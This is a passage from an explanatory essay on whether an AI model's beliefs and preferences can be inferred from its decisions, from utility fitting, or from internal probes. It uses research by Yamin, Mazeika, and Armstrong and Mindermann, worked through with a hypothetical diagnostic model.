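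If the prompts about probabilities had changed only the models' beliefs, the models should have improved most where their reports had been least accurate in ways that affected their decisions. Instead, the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues also allowed the models' utilities to change. After seeing a probability, the models acted as if declining to decide had become worse relative to making an error.

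The correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 are less impressive than they look, because both use costs estimated from the decisions they are meant to predict. The failed prediction for the probability prompts doesn't have this problem, but it has more than one possible explanation. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed the models' effective preferences as well as their information. But the reported probabilities may not have been the beliefs behind the original decisions, in which case the original cost estimates were wrong.

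Another result makes it especially hard to choose between these explanations. The estimated costs also changed substantially when the prompt simply repeated the probability the model had reported. If the model already believed that number and used it, repeating it should have made no difference. Either the model wasn't basing its decisions on the number before, or reading it changed how the model weighed its errors, and we can't tell which from the decisions alone.

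This is a problem for using the picnic example's forecaster test on the diagnostic model. If we tell the model that a patient has a 30% chance of illness and it accepts the figure, a cautious model should declare her ill and an alarmist one should declare her healthy. But the figure might also change how the model weighs its errors, as may have happened with these models.

### Preferences over outcomes

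We can infer little about what a model wants in general from how it weighs errors in diagnosis. In *Utility engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) approach the broader question by asking models to choose between outcomes and fitting a utility function to the answers. As Yamin and colleagues describe it, a model might have to choose between a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse.

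Although these outcomes are simply given, the model's ranking of them can still depend on its beliefs, because an outcome like a fall in poverty can come about in many ways. The outcome's utility is an average over those ways, weighted by their probabilities, like the desirability of a proposition in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose the fitted utility of a 10% fall in poverty is 7, on a scale where no real change is worth 0. The model may be certain that the fall would be real and value it at 7. Or it may value a real fall at 10 and assign a 30% probability to officials having only changed how they measure poverty. We can describe the outcome in more detail to rule out the change in measurement, but the fall could still come about in more than one way.

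It is also unclear what a model's answers about outcomes show about its behavior. A utility function fitted to those answers may predict further answers but not how hard the model would work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. In tests by Yamin and colleagues, models' stated costs often did not match their own diagnoses. To show that a fitted utility function describes a goal, we would need to show that offering the model an outcome it ranks highly changes what it does on an unrelated task.

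### Agents that pursue their goals badly

So far we have assumed that agents choose what is best according to their beliefs and desires, apart from some random error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into choices, possibly badly. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that always maximises its reward function behaves just like an agent that has the opposite reward function and always minimises it.

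Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest combination of goals and planner (the way an agent turns its goals into actions) need not be the right one, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any other. For example, a planner that always does the worst thing by the agent's goals is hardly more complicated than one that always does the best. They conclude that we have to add assumptions about what the agent wants or how it goes wrong, and that we can't get these assumptions from its behaviour.

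Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows more explanations of the diagnostic model's behaviour. For example, the model might have accurate beliefs and count both errors equally, but make a mistake when it combines its beliefs with the costs of those errors. If we learned that the model always minimized its expected costs, we could rule out such a mistake, but we still couldn't tell whether the model was cautious or alarmist. Making AI systems more rational would therefore help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it wouldn't tell us which of the equivalent pairs of beliefs and desires a rational system has.

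### What a model's internals could add

Realists about belief would say that we should look for the beliefs themselves, which is easier with an AI model than with a person. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record all of its internal activity, change part of it, and observe the effects. A common method is to train a probe, a small program meant to read a piece of information from this activity. Yamin and colleagues note that probes can detect whether a model is processing a true claim or a false one, but that researchers usually train them on examples labeled with the right answers, so what a probe finds may not be something the model itself believes.

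Suppose we train a probe to estimate the probability of illness from the diagnostic model's internal signals, using the records of patients whose illnesses we know, and it gives 20% for patients at the model's threshold. This doesn't show that the model is cautious. An alarmist model would contain a signal that stood for 50% in these cases, but since only 20% of such patients are ill, the probe would learn to read that signal as 20%. Its estimate would match the rate of illness among these patients but not the probability the model assigned.

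To find out what a signal stands for, we have to look at how the model uses it. We could give the model other tasks that depend on the probability of illness but not on how bad each diagnostic error is, such as estimating how many of a hundred similar patients are ill. The model is cautious if the same signal leads it to answer 20 and it gives missed cases extra weight only when it makes a diagnosis. It is alarmist if the signal leads it to answer 50 and it gives the two errors equal weight in a diagnosis.

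We would also need to show that these parts of the model work separately, like the two brain states in the weather example. Changing the signal for the probability of illness should affect both the model's diagnoses and its estimates, while changing whatever represents how bad each error would be should affect only its diagnoses. Richens and colleagues warn that experiments like these can be circular if we use them to prove that a model has beliefs about the world at all, because we have to assume that it will respond sensibly to the change.

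If experiments found no such separation, the inseparability view might be right about the model, and there might be no answer to whether it was cautious or alarmist. Yamin and colleagues' probability prompts give weak evidence of something like this inseparability, because a prompt about one component seemed to change the other. But a model with separate beliefs and costs could respond the same way if it took the mention of a probability as a hint that the user wanted a definite diagnosis.
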